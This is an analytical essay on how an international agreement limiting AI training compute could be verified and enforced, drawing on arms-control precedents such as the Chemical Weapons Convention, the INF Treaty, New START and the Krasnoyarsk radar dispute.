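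An inspectorate could staff these visits. If every alarm led to a week's visit by ten people, 60 visits a year would require about 15 full-time inspectors, each working 40 weeks a year, and the OPCW has about 100 inspectors. Political tolerance would limit inspections before staffing did. With 200 of the 500 sites in the United States, false alarms alone would bring foreign inspectors to American companies 24 times a year, compared with the total of 18 inspections a year that New START allowed Russia.

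If false alarms were frequent, an inspection would carry little stigma, but a guilty government could easily dismiss a real alarm as another mistake.

The network could give an operator ten days to explain an anomaly, as states have under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and send inspectors only if the explanation was unsatisfactory. If nine out of ten honest operators satisfied the network, the 60 unnecessary visits would fall to six. Operators that were cheating would also offer explanations, and would gain ten days to prepare for a visit, so every operator should have to preserve its records from the moment of the alarm.

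Hidden sites are a bigger difficulty, because the 500 data centres in this example are already known. To find others, the network would have to monitor every large electricity user. At the same 1% error rate, monthly checks of 10,000 factories, warehouses and data centres would produce 1,200 false alarms a year. Sites with their own generators might not appear in the grid data at all. The network would need to combine several kinds of evidence before sending inspectors to an undeclared building, and an analyst's judgment would then probably replace the automatic rule.

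### Who sets the alarm level

Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the system less sensitive, but it will then miss more breaches. Suppose the system compares each data centre's power use with the work its operator has declared. At honest sites the two differ by random amounts, with a standard deviation of 5%. A forbidden run adds 15% to power use.

| Alarm rule | False alarms a year at 500 sites | Chance of catching a three-month run |
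|---|---|---|
| Reading at least 11.6% too high | 60 | 98% |
| Reading at least 15.5% too high | 6 | 85% |
| At least 11.6% too high two months running | 0.6 | 70% |

The middle rule cuts false alarms by 90% and still catches most runs of this size, though it would do worse against a smaller run. The last rule looks attractive if inspections are politically difficult, but its figures assume that random errors are independent from month to month. A faulty meter or a new cooling system could cause an alarm in both months, so the real number of false alarms would be higher. The rule also lets a forbidden run continue for at least a month longer.

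The choice between these rules depends on how a government weighs an unnecessary inspection against a missed breach, which is not a scientific question. Alarm levels also determine how many inspections each country receives, so negotiators would bargain over them much as Kennedy and Khrushchev bargained over whether to allow three inspections or seven. A country with many data centres would want a less sensitive alarm, but so would a country that intended to cheat, and other countries might find it hard to tell the two motives apart.

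Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration of the triggers to later work. One option is to run the network for a year or two without any inspections, count the alarms, and have the parties write an agreed level into the treaty. This would be safer than letting the organisation's technical staff choose the level, because the parties would then argue about who those staff were and who had written the software. The test ban is a precedent, since its sensors operate even though nobody can yet use its inspection rights.

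The level of power use that triggers an alarm would have to be updated repeatedly, because normal use will shift as operators install new chips and software. An alarm set for last year's data centres could wrongly flag many of the current ones. If every update needed the agreement of both Washington and Beijing, either could make the system less reliable over time by refusing.

### Whether a major power would open the door

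With automatic triggers, nobody has to make an accusation to start an inspection, but a country can still refuse to let inspectors in. The North Korean case already worked somewhat like this. The agency became suspicious because of its own laboratory results, and its board supported the inspection without a vote. North Korea still refused, even though it was a small, poor country facing a united board.

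A major power could refuse an inspection more easily. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which Congress passed in 1998, lets the president deny an inspection of any American facility if the inspection might threaten national security, even though Wasil and colleagues describe a chemical challenge inspection as one that a member state cannot refuse. If the United States kept that option for chemical plants, it would almost certainly want it for data centres that serve its intelligence agencies. China would presumably insist on the same.

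Monitored states could also avoid triggering an inspection by cutting off the data that would reveal a breach. Governments can order grid operators and cloud companies to stop sharing data, and operators could stop volunteering their readings. The agreement would need to treat missing data as an anomaly. It could also protect each side's own monitoring from interference. In the Uppsala dataset, all ten clauses against interfering with another state's monitoring and all seven bans on concealment come from bilateral treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would like a multilateral AI treaty to keep such monitoring unobstructed too, which would be new.

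A major power might still admit inspectors if it had nothing to hide and wanted the other side to keep admitting them. This is the best reason to expect cooperation between two countries that inspect each other regularly. The reason fails in the most important case, when a government is hiding a breach and expects inspectors to find it.

Even then, an automatic alarm could have some effect. North Korea's refusal became part of the case against it, and the board found it in non-compliance without knowing how much plutonium was missing. An AI agreement could likewise treat refusing an inspection after an alarm as a breach, with a deadline of days rather than weeks. The other parties would then have to decide how to respond. Parties to the chemical convention have avoided that decision by never requesting an inspection.

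## Checking compliance without exposing secrets

A government may refuse an inspection even when it has no breach to hide. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still kept UN inspectors out of some buildings. Most were Saddam Hussein's palaces or belonged to the security office that protected him and had once hidden the weapons. The United States was trying to get him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the refusals as evidence of weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

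*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses this case to support the general argument that the need for inspections can prevent an agreement even when both sides would be better off with one. Each side needs enough access to detect the other's cheating, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war or an arms race. When the least access that would deter cheating is more than the inspected state can safely give, there is no agreement.

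### The two conditions for an agreement

In their model, one state can arm secretly and the other can monitor it. The arming state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to try to build a new weapon. An attempt costs money and may take several periods to succeed. Until it succeeds, the monitoring state has some chance of detecting it, and can respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or building up its own forces.

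If future payoffs count almost as much as present ones, cheating does not pay when:

[s + d(1 − s)] × V ≥ s × G − k

Here s is the chance that an attempt succeeds in one period, and d is the chance that monitors detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded. V is the most the agreement can offer the arming state for complying, G is what that state would gain from the weapon, and k is the cost of the attempt.

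Suppose V is 100, G is 500 and k is 5. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success in each period, monitors need at least a 39% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success doubles to 20% and nothing else changes, they need 94%. A state that can arm quickly therefore has to accept much closer monitoring.

The other condition limits how much access is safe. More access improves the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict, and beyond some point that state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. If that point is the level of access that gives a 60% chance of detection, the two states can make a deal in the slower case but not in the faster one.

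Coe and Vaynman also find that if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly the other side could respond. Perfect monitoring would leave the slower state no worse off than it would be without an agreement, and both states would save the cost of arming.

That result is harder to apply to AI, because training a model can earn money as well as add to a state's power. A limit would reduce that income, leaving less for the two sides to share. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that their model omits the cost of restricting civilian activity. They give the example of a ban on all mechanised vehicles between the world wars, which might have made armies easier to monitor but would have been very expensive. Better protection for secrets would therefore remove one obstacle to an AI agreement, but the two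 governments might still not want one.

### What the historical cases support

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s fit the model well. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could detect a large violation without inspections. The great powers agreed to limit battleships but never their armies and air forces, where verifying limits would have required inspectors.

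Britain resisted those inspections because it had too few weapons. Its First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and the promise would have looked worthless if the French had seen how low British stocks were. An AI inspection could embarrass a country in the same way, for example by showing that its best laboratory was further behind than its rivals believed.

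The INF Treaty negotiations suggest that inspections become easier to accept when they pose less risk to secrets. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere, at any time, then decided it could not accept them at its own sites. In the second round of talks, it proposed access to only one production facility, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their military's objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting its strength.

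Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. The cases are good evidence that governments worried about the trade-off and bargained over it, but weaker evidence that removing it would have led to an agreement. Coe and Vaynman think the Iraq war would have been avoided without the trade-off, but the United States was also trying to remove Saddam, and proof that he had disarmed might not have changed that.

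One remedy they suggest is a third party that sees everything and reports only whether a state is complying. This works only if both sides trust the third party to report honestly and keep out spies, and the inspectors in Iraq failed to keep spies out. Nuclear negotiators have therefore also tried to restrict what inspectors can see, or to use machines to inspect instead.

### Nuclear methods for hiding secrets

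The simplest method is to cover whatever the inspector does not need to see. Countries did this with warheads at missile bases under START I and New START. New START also let inspectors use neutron detectors, but only to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear, not to study warheads.

The INF Treaty relied more on instruments. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a detector that measured the neutrons coming from a missile's warheads. The banned SS-20 carried three warheads and the permitted SS-25 carried one, so inspectors could tell them apart without opening the missile.

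Managed access applies the same idea to a whole building. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host of a challenge inspection can remove sensitive papers, shroud equipment, and limit chemical analysis to whether a banned substance is present. It can also let inspectors choose a random sample of rooms instead of seeing all of them. Since nobody has requested a challenge inspection, states have tried these rules only in practice inspections. The IAEA's Additional Protocols also provide for managed access, and the agency has used it in real inspections.

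Managed access suits a data centre poorly. One of the convention's measures lets the host log off its computers and turn off displays. At a chemical plant this protects files that have little to do with the inspection, but at a data centre it would hide what the computers are doing, which is what the inspector has come to find out.

An information barrier goes further by putting a machine between the inspector and the secret. In the late 1990s the United States, Russia and the IAEA began developing one for plutonium from dismantled weapons. Detectors inside a sealed system would measure the plutonium, and a computer would compare its mass and composition with agreed thresholds. The inspector would see only a green or red light.

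These barriers have worked in demonstrations, but no treaty has used one. The main difficulty is that both sides fear the machine is rigged. The host worries that it secretly records the measurements, while the inspector worries that it always shows green. Britain and Norway later built a barrier together so that both could examine the design, and practised with mock weapons. Physicists at Princeton tested a method that compares an object with a trusted reference without recording the design of either, but they used metal cubes rather than weapons.

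### The AI counterparts

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides checking a data-centre agreement into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that declared chips did nothing else, and that there are no large hidden sites. A cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst. If they have a 95% chance of catching a breach in three of the tasks and a 20% chance in the other, their real chance of catching the cheat is about 20%.

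They propose six layers of checks, and each could in principle cover all four tasks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence.

The table below covers the technical methods, including two that support the sensors and taps. Its time estimates come from *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) and assume a serious effort.

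| Method | What it can prove | What it could leak | Maturity | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-signed records | Which code and data produced a model | Little if the chip is secure, possibly the model if it is not | Basic features exist on some leading chips | Potentially rapid for existing features, several years for new ones |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | The model and its data, if someone compromises the tap | Mostly designs | Perhaps several months |
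| Power sensors | Whether total chip use fits the declarations | Work schedules, outages and spare capacity | Meters exist, but the analysis is unfinished | Perhaps several months |
| Partial re-running | Whether declared training produced the declared model | Samples of the model, code and data | Known method, but a developer may be able to fake the results | Depends on trusted hardware and better tests |
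| Jointly trusted data centre | Whether a model passes an agreed test | Anything brought inside, if security fails | Still needs a practical plan | A few years, as part of a full system |

### Chips that sign their own records

A chip can help prove what it did if it starts only with approved software and contains a secret key its owner cannot read. As with a chained log, the software calculates a short code, in this case from the training program, the data and the finished model. The chip signs this code with its key, so inspectors can later confirm which chip produced it.

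Confidential computing, a feature already available on some chips, can keep both the developer's model and the inspector's questions private during a test. Each side supplies its material in encrypted form, and both read the program that will combine them. The chip decrypts everything in a protected area and outputs only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy group. The pilot was useful practice, but the participants were cooperating and had no reason to attack each other's hardware.

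Two hostile governments would attack this security hardware, and similar hardware has been broken before. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. For 2024, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's products for confidential computing and related functions. A flaw in the chip itself may force the owner to replace the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

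Washington and Beijing would also have to trust chips that the other country's companies had designed. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Inspectors could take apart a random sample of chips, but they would need the real design to compare them with, and Nvidia and Huawei guard their designs closely.

### Taps and sensors

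Both groups see advantages in separate monitoring devices. A tap or sensor doesn't need to be as fast as an AI chip, so a factory can make it with older, simpler technology while both parties watch. The parties can install it beside existing chips and take samples apart to look for hidden functions.

A network tap records part of the data moving between chips, and inspectors check whether it fits the declared work. Engineers would have to redesign hardware that manufacturers often package with the chips to record all the traffic. Inspectors also cannot check encrypted traffic unless the owner shares the key. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a schematic design for a gateway that captures a cluster's traffic for later checking without requiring both sides to trust the same processor. It does not cover undeclared chips.

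Power sensors reveal less about the model but are also less precise. If the readings at a site with 100,000 H100s could be wrong by 5%, the operator could hide the work of 5,000 chips. Those chips would need about 19 months to perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If training became three times as efficient, they could produce an equally capable model in a little over six months. Sensors would therefore work best early in an agreement, before small amounts of hidden computing became dangerous.

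Harack and colleagues think separate devices might take as little as several months to design, build and deploy. That seems optimistic for a national system. They also say the difficulty, cost and time of installing the network version at scale are still unknown, and Baker and colleagues estimate that precise monitoring could require a device for every chip, or millions of devices. Little money has been available. Baker and colleagues record $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading family of designs, about the price of 140 H100s.

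### Re-running part of the training

Sensors can show how hard the chips worked, but inspectors also need to know whether the chips ran the declared training. They can check by repeating a small part of it.

During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model's weights and gives the inspectors a code calculated from it. Afterwards the inspectors choose some of the intervals between copies at random. They start from one saved copy, run the declared program on the declared data, and see whether they get the next copy. If 5% of the intervals are false, checking 60 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one:

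1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 95%

The computation required depends on the length of each interval. If the developer divides a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP into 1,000 equal intervals, repeating 60 of them takes 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or nearly six months on a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s. With 10,000 intervals, the same check takes about 17 days, but the developer has to store ten times as many copies.

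Repeating a training run rarely gives exactly the same numbers, especially on different chips, so inspectors must accept small differences. A developer might exploit this margin, or design data and code that make a false training history look real. Baker and colleagues list tests for such fakes as an unsolved problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates methods for proving how a model was trained as needing further research and development.

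Inspectors need the developer's code, data and weights to repeat the training, so where to do it is another problem. Baker and colleagues suggest a small cluster whose chips the inspecting side supplies and secures, while the developer's side controls the building and everything that leaves it. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. The developer would bring in encrypted material. The centre would confirm that this material matched the codes from the original run, then carry out the inspector's secret tests and release only the results.

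This resembles the plutonium barrier, with a data centre in place of the sealed detector. The data centre would attract spies, because material from both countries' most advanced models would pass through it.

Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. The estimate comes from people who want the work done, and much of it concerns equipment that nobody has tested against a hostile state. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification mechanisms, covers only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which could easily take longer to solve than the engineering.

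Whistleblower programmes could start sooner. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees read some of their company's declarations in private and meet inspectors regularly, so that a meeting would not mark anyone as an informer. They count 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, any of whom might notice a false declaration. But as AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will be able to notice one.

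### Whether better analysis defeats the protection

In *AI Verification* (April 2026), Harack argued that new tools could make AI rules credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. Four months later, Daley objected in *War on the Rocks* that the same advances make it easier to extract secrets from whatever a state discloses. A series of compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and gaps in chip use might show how reliable a country's computing is. Analysts could combine these with satellite images, power use and job advertisements. They could also store the reports and re-examine them years later with better AI.

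Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability. The evidence of compliance must be separable from everything else, and the inspected state must be able to check what the other side collected, kept and passed on. In his view, no one has shown that this can be achieved against a determined state.

Cryptography is effective against one part of the objection, the theft of a model through the verification system. If inspectors receive 1,000 yes-or-no answers a year, they learn at most 1,000 bits. A model with a trillion weights of eight bits each contains 8 trillion bits, so copying it this way would take 8 billion years.

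Sites could also disguise the timing of their reports fairly easily. Every site could send one code of the same length each day, whether its chips were busy, idle or broken. The code would need a random component, because otherwise a rival could guess likely contents, such as a particular number of chips, and check each guess against the code.

Some cryptographic commitments, which fix a piece of data without revealing it, also partly address Daley's worry about future analysis. They hide the data even from someone with unlimited computing power. However, a developer with unlimited computing power could change the data without detection, and no scheme can rule out both risks. For an AI agreement, permanent secrecy seems the better choice, because the record only has to resist tampering until inspectors have checked it.

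Even a small amount of information can be valuable. A single bit can reveal that a rival has started a very large training run. If the agreement is meant to give warning of such runs, any verification method that works must reveal them. Encryption can protect a chip inventory on its way to the inspectors, but they still need an address to visit and a chip count to compare with what they find.

A declaration leaks only what a rival would not have learned anyway. Satellites will find a 140-megawatt data centre with or without a treaty, so declaring its location reveals little. A list of its tenants or a record of its outages reveals much more, and the parties should leave such details out of their declarations unless a particular check needs them.

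Cryptographic checks also depend on physical access. Inspectors can't rely on a signature if someone has copied the key, or on a network tap if the operator has added a second cable. Harack and colleagues assume mutual inspection and continuous monitoring of all the hardware involved. Inspectors would therefore see the buildings, equipment and security arrangements even if they never saw the model.

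A failed test is the hardest case, because it may mean that the developer broke the rules or that a sensor failed, and the developer may be able to prove its innocence only by revealing more. Baker and colleagues discuss physically isolating human auditors, or using AI auditors whose memory the parties could wipe afterwards, but consider it unclear when AI systems will be reliable enough for this. Until then, the two governments would have to agree in advance how much more an inspector could see after a failed test, and a state with valuable secrets might choose to remain under suspicion rather than allow the inspection, as Iraq did.

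## How two superpowers answer each other's breaches

A government that catches a rival breaking an agreement must decide how to respond, and no court or police force can act in its place. Fred Iklé, a RAND Corporation analyst who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this point in a January 1961 article, "After Detection—What?" American experts were then arguing about how to detect a secret nuclear test. Iklé thought a government planning one would also ask what would happen if it was caught. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes his warning that detection will not deter a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

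In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Iklé considered four possible reactions to a breach: world opinion, a political response by the injured country, military steps to restore the balance, and steps that go further. He expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He thought sanctions would work better on cautious governments than on adventurous ones, and that the injured country might drop sanctions to protect policies it cared about more.

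Restoring the balance has a different weakness. A country has little reason not to cheat if the worst that can happen is a return to the position before the treaty. Iklé therefore wanted the injured country to be visibly ready to do more than restore the balance, which meant spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race.

### When cheating pays

Some simple arithmetic shows how much the reaction matters. Suppose that undetected cheating is worth G to a state. If the other side catches it, the state loses that gain and also suffers a loss of S. With a chance p of detection, cheating is worth on average:

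(1 − p) × G − p × S

This is negative, so cheating does not pay, when p is greater than G ÷ (G + S). If G is 1, the required chance of detection depends on S as follows:

| Loss if caught (S) | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 0 (the balance is merely restored) | 100% |

Better inspections raise p, but they cannot make up for a reaction that costs the cheat almost nothing.

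Delay makes deterrence harder still. If the cheat gets half its gain before the other side reacts, the required chance of detection becomes G ÷ (G/2 + S). With S at 1, that is 67% instead of 50%. With S at 0.1, it is 167%, so even certain detection would not deter cheating.

Neither superpower could realistically bomb the other for breaking a treaty, and sanctions had limited effect on countries that size. The main risk for a cheat was that the other side could respond in kind. That risk is a strong deterrent if the cheat fears the other side's missiles more than it wants its own, but a weak one if the other side has no use for the banned weapon or the cheat would be happy to see the treaty end.

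Five cases show how this worked in practice.

| Case | Breach | How it came to light | Response | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | A warning radar in a forbidden place | US intelligence | Refusal to conclude START | 6 years from discovery to admission | Soviets demolished it |
| INF eliminations | Undisclosed missiles in Eastern Europe | East German disclosure | Protests, later pressure and money | Up to 12 years | Their owners destroyed them |
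| Russia's INF missile | A cruise missile of banned range | US intelligence | Talks, then US withdrawal | 6 years from first complaint to withdrawal | Russia kept the missile |
| New START | Refusal of inspections | Russia announced it | US withheld data and access | 10 months to full countermeasures | Inspections never resumed |
| Biological weapons | A secret Soviet programme | A defector | Private pressure, then mutual visits | 3 years from defection to agreement on visits | Military laboratories stayed closed |

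### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against missiles, because each wanted to be sure its retaliation would get through. A nationwide defence needs huge radars to track incoming warheads. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) cites an estimate that the Soviets took five to seven years to build such a radar. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward.

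In July 1983 American intelligence found a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was more than 700 km from the nearest border and faced northeast across Soviet territory. One of its two buildings eventually reached 270 feet. Analysts thought work had started in 1981 or 1982, so even a project this large had escaped notice for a year or more.

The Soviets said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but they more likely chose the site to save money. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) draws on a book by two former Soviet arms control experts, who wrote that a legal site such as Norilsk, in the far north, would have been much harder to build on. According to Russian commentators cited by Koch and colleagues, Moscow expected the Americans to find the radar quickly and treat it as a technicality. In terms of the formula, the Soviets judged p correctly but underestimated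 S.

In December 1986 Katayev (1986), a Soviet official, admitted in an internal note that the radar contradicted the ABM Treaty. In public, his government kept denying this and sought something in return for giving up the radar. From 1985 it offered to stop construction if the United States stopped modernising its own radars in Greenland and England. *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, a November 1987 memo by Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues, suggested dismantling the equipment as a last resort if both sides promised not to leave the treaty for ten years. The following year, the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported a similar public offer. Gorbachev then proposed turning the site into an international space centre.

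Washington rejected all of this, and in September 1989 Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that a station "as big as an Egyptian pyramid" had openly violated the treaty (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*, 1989). He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Koch and colleagues find this hard to believe, partly because Shevardnadze had co-signed the 1987 memo.

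The United States protested firmly but took rather limited action. In May 1986 President Reagan stopped observing the limits of SALT II, an unratified treaty on long-range weapons, in response to Soviet violations generally. But he promised not to deploy more missiles and bombers than the Soviets, and he ordered no response specifically to the radar. In March 1987 he called compliance with past agreements an essential condition for new ones, but he signed the INF Treaty that December. This is much what Iklé had predicted, since the United States wanted a new treaty more than it wanted to punish the violations.

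The U.S. threat to withhold START was probably the one that mattered, because Gorbachev wanted the treaty. The U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) ruled out signing START while the radar stood. It also warned that Washington might declare a material breach, a violation serious enough to let the other party suspend or end a treaty. Demolition was under way by May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990), and the two presidents signed START in July 1991.

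The Krasnoyarsk radar is the best evidence that one superpower can make another correct a breach, but the circumstances were favourable. The Soviets never finished the radar, so six years of argument did the United States little harm. Koch and colleagues also concede that the Soviet Union might have held out longer under a different leader.

They also argue that bilateral agreements are generally easier to enforce than multilateral ones. Their evidence is four cases, of which Krasnoyarsk is the only purely bilateral one and the only success. The others are Germany after the First World War, Iraq and North Korea, which differed from the Soviet Union in much more than the number of countries trying to enforce the rules. Their point about allies is more convincing. America's NATO allies agreed that the radar was illegal but took it less seriously, and if they had been parties to the treaty,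 they would probably not have spent six years insisting that it be demolished. Roberts adds that many allies distrusted American evidence after the Reagan administration failed to substantiate claims of Soviet chemical and biological attacks in Asia. Because the treaty had only two parties, Washington could act without persuading them.

### Disputes behind closed doors

The United States first raised the Krasnoyarsk radar in the Standing Consultative Commission, which the two countries had set up under their 1972 agreements. American and Soviet officials met there in private to discuss suspected breaches, ambiguous events and unintended interference with each other's satellites. Later treaties had similar bodies, such as the INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission and New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission. None of these bodies could impose a ruling, because every decision needed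 both sides' agreement.

The commissions were useful when neither side wanted a fight. In 1976, the Soviets admitted that they were late in dismantling 41 old missile launchers, which they had to remove as new submarines entered service. They agreed to finish by June and to start no sea trials of further replacement submarines until then. The Americans accepted this, and the Soviets did the work. Privacy helped because a government could correct a mistake or explain an odd-looking building without doing so in public.

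Privacy also made it easier to stall. Soviet delegates argued that nobody could judge the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar until it was switched on. By then it would have been too late to stop it. In their 1987 memo, Zaikov and colleagues proposed leaving other American accusations to the commission instead of discussing them at the coming summit. The Krasnoyarsk dispute progressed only after ministers and presidents took it up.

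### The missiles that both sides destroyed, and one that Russia built

The INF Treaty is the strongest case for reciprocity. In the three years to June 1991, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American, with inspectors from the other side watching. If either had stopped, the other could have kept whatever missiles it still had. Neither government needed to prove a breach to protect itself, because neither was ever far ahead of the other in disarming.

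The declared missiles caused little trouble, but in 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23s, a Soviet missile that the treaty banned. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have them too. Moscow had transferred the missiles before signing the treaty and had not told the Americans, who accused it of bad faith. The new governments in Eastern Europe had little reason to keep the missiles, but destroying them still took years. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, Slovakia destroyed its last ones in October 2000 after much American prodding, and Bulgaria finished in 2002 with American money.

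Russia's later breach was more serious. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and the United States said a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, fell within that range. In November 2018, Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, gave what The Diplomat (2018) describes as the most detailed account to date. He said Russia had flown the missile well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permitted for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and had then tested it over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Each test could look legal by itself, but together they let Russia develop a banned missile.

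Baker counts this among the breaches that verification caught. American intelligence detected it, as the treaty's inspections had ended 13 years before Washington made its accusation public in July 2014.

Detection did not stop Russia's missile programme. The U.S. State Department's *Russia's Violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) says that the United States approached Russian officials more than 30 times from 2013, and that Russia denied for over four years that the missile existed. Russia later acknowledged the missile but said its range was legal. It also accused the United States of violating the treaty with armed drones, target missiles used in defence tests, and land-based Mk 41 launchers. The treaty's commission met in November 2016, but Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes* found no sign of progress. By late 2018 Russia had deployed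 several battalions with the missile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

In *How to Respond to Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Acton (2014) already noted calls for President Obama to retaliate by leaving the INF Treaty or other treaties, but Obama stayed in the INF Treaty. President Trump announced in October 2018 that he would leave it, gave formal notice in February 2019 and withdrew on 2 August, according to a timeline by NTI (2019), an American non-profit group. On 18 August the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned, and Vladimir Putin vowed to match any American deployments (Defense One's *What Happens After the INF Treaty?*, 2019).

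This was a response in kind, but it probably did not punish Russia much. In 2016 Putin had complained that almost all of Russia's neighbours had missiles of this range while none of America's did, so Moscow may have been glad to see the ban go. Arms Control Wonk guesses that Russian generals wanted back the missiles Gorbachev had given up, and that Trump's withdrawal let Moscow spread the blame. The chairman of the US House foreign affairs committee said that Trump had played into Putin's hands (Arms Control Association, 2019). Supporters of the withdrawal answered that the United States should not be the only party keeping the treaty. Some also wanted to counter China, which the treaty had never covered, so the withdrawal was only partly a response to Russia's breach.

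### New START's slow end

Russia breached New START openly. The United States and Russia had paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia refused, arguing that Western restrictions on visas and flights would prevent its own inspectors from reaching the United States. In November it postponed a meeting of the treaty's commission shortly before the scheduled start. The State Department told Congress in January 2023 that Russia was not complying, and a month later Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine.

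The United States replied with countermeasures, which in international law are otherwise illegal steps that an injured state may take to press the other side to comply again. They must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. In March 2023 Washington withheld its six-monthly data. In June it also stopped most notifications about its missiles and launchers, revoked Russian inspectors' visas, and stopped sharing flight-test data. It offered to reverse these steps if Russia returned to compliance.

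Russia did not return. One likely reason is that withholding equal amounts of information harmed it less than it harmed the United States. Much of what American notifications contained can be pieced together from budgets, congressional hearings and the press, while Russia publishes far less. Russia had announced the refusal itself, so detection was certain, but this made no difference.

Both governments still said they would stay below New START's limits on warheads and launchers. Reciprocity had more force here, because each could load stored warheads onto existing missiles if the other exceeded the limits. But without inspections, neither could check the other's count with much confidence. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same, though his offer did not restore inspections. The treaty expired in February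 2026.

### The laboratories that stayed closed

A country that does not want to respond to a breach in kind can press the violator privately, as Britain and the United States did over Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons programme. They began pressing Moscow after a 1989 defection exposed the programme. In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had existed and ordered it to stop. That September the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit one another's civilian biological sites, and later military ones.

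American and British experts visited Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russians visited American and British ones in return, including premises of the drug company Pfizer. The three governments then failed to agree on rules for the military sites, and the process had lapsed by about 1996. Western inspectors never got into Russia's main military biological laboratories. In 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department was still raising concerns about Russian compliance with the ban on biological weapons.

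The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969 and had no wish to build them again, so Russia did not need to fear an American programme in reply. Washington had other ways to apply pressure, such as cutting the more than $1 billion a year it was spending on threat reduction in the former Soviet Union. But that money went partly to securing and dismantling nuclear weapons, so cutting it would have left them less secure. American officials also wanted Yeltsin to stay in power. S was small because almost anything that would have hurt Russia would have hurt the United States too.

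Evidence was also a problem, because satellites could show a half-built radar but not what a laboratory was growing. Even on site, visitors had to work out whether equipment was for vaccines or weapons, and Russia had some control over what they saw.

### Whether good compliance proves much

Serious breaches make up a small part of the American-Russian record, which might suggest that enforcement matters less than Iklé thought. In the 1990s a group of scholars argued this about international agreements in general. They found that states mostly comply even with little threat of punishment, and that breaches usually result from vague rules, a lack of capacity or changed circumstances. They recommended talking through the problem and warned that retaliation could set off a long series of retaliations.

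Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that the record may show only that states promise little. They compare treaties to a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals but still makes few mistakes. The rehearsals may have been unnecessary, or the conductor may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign, and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect somebody to break.

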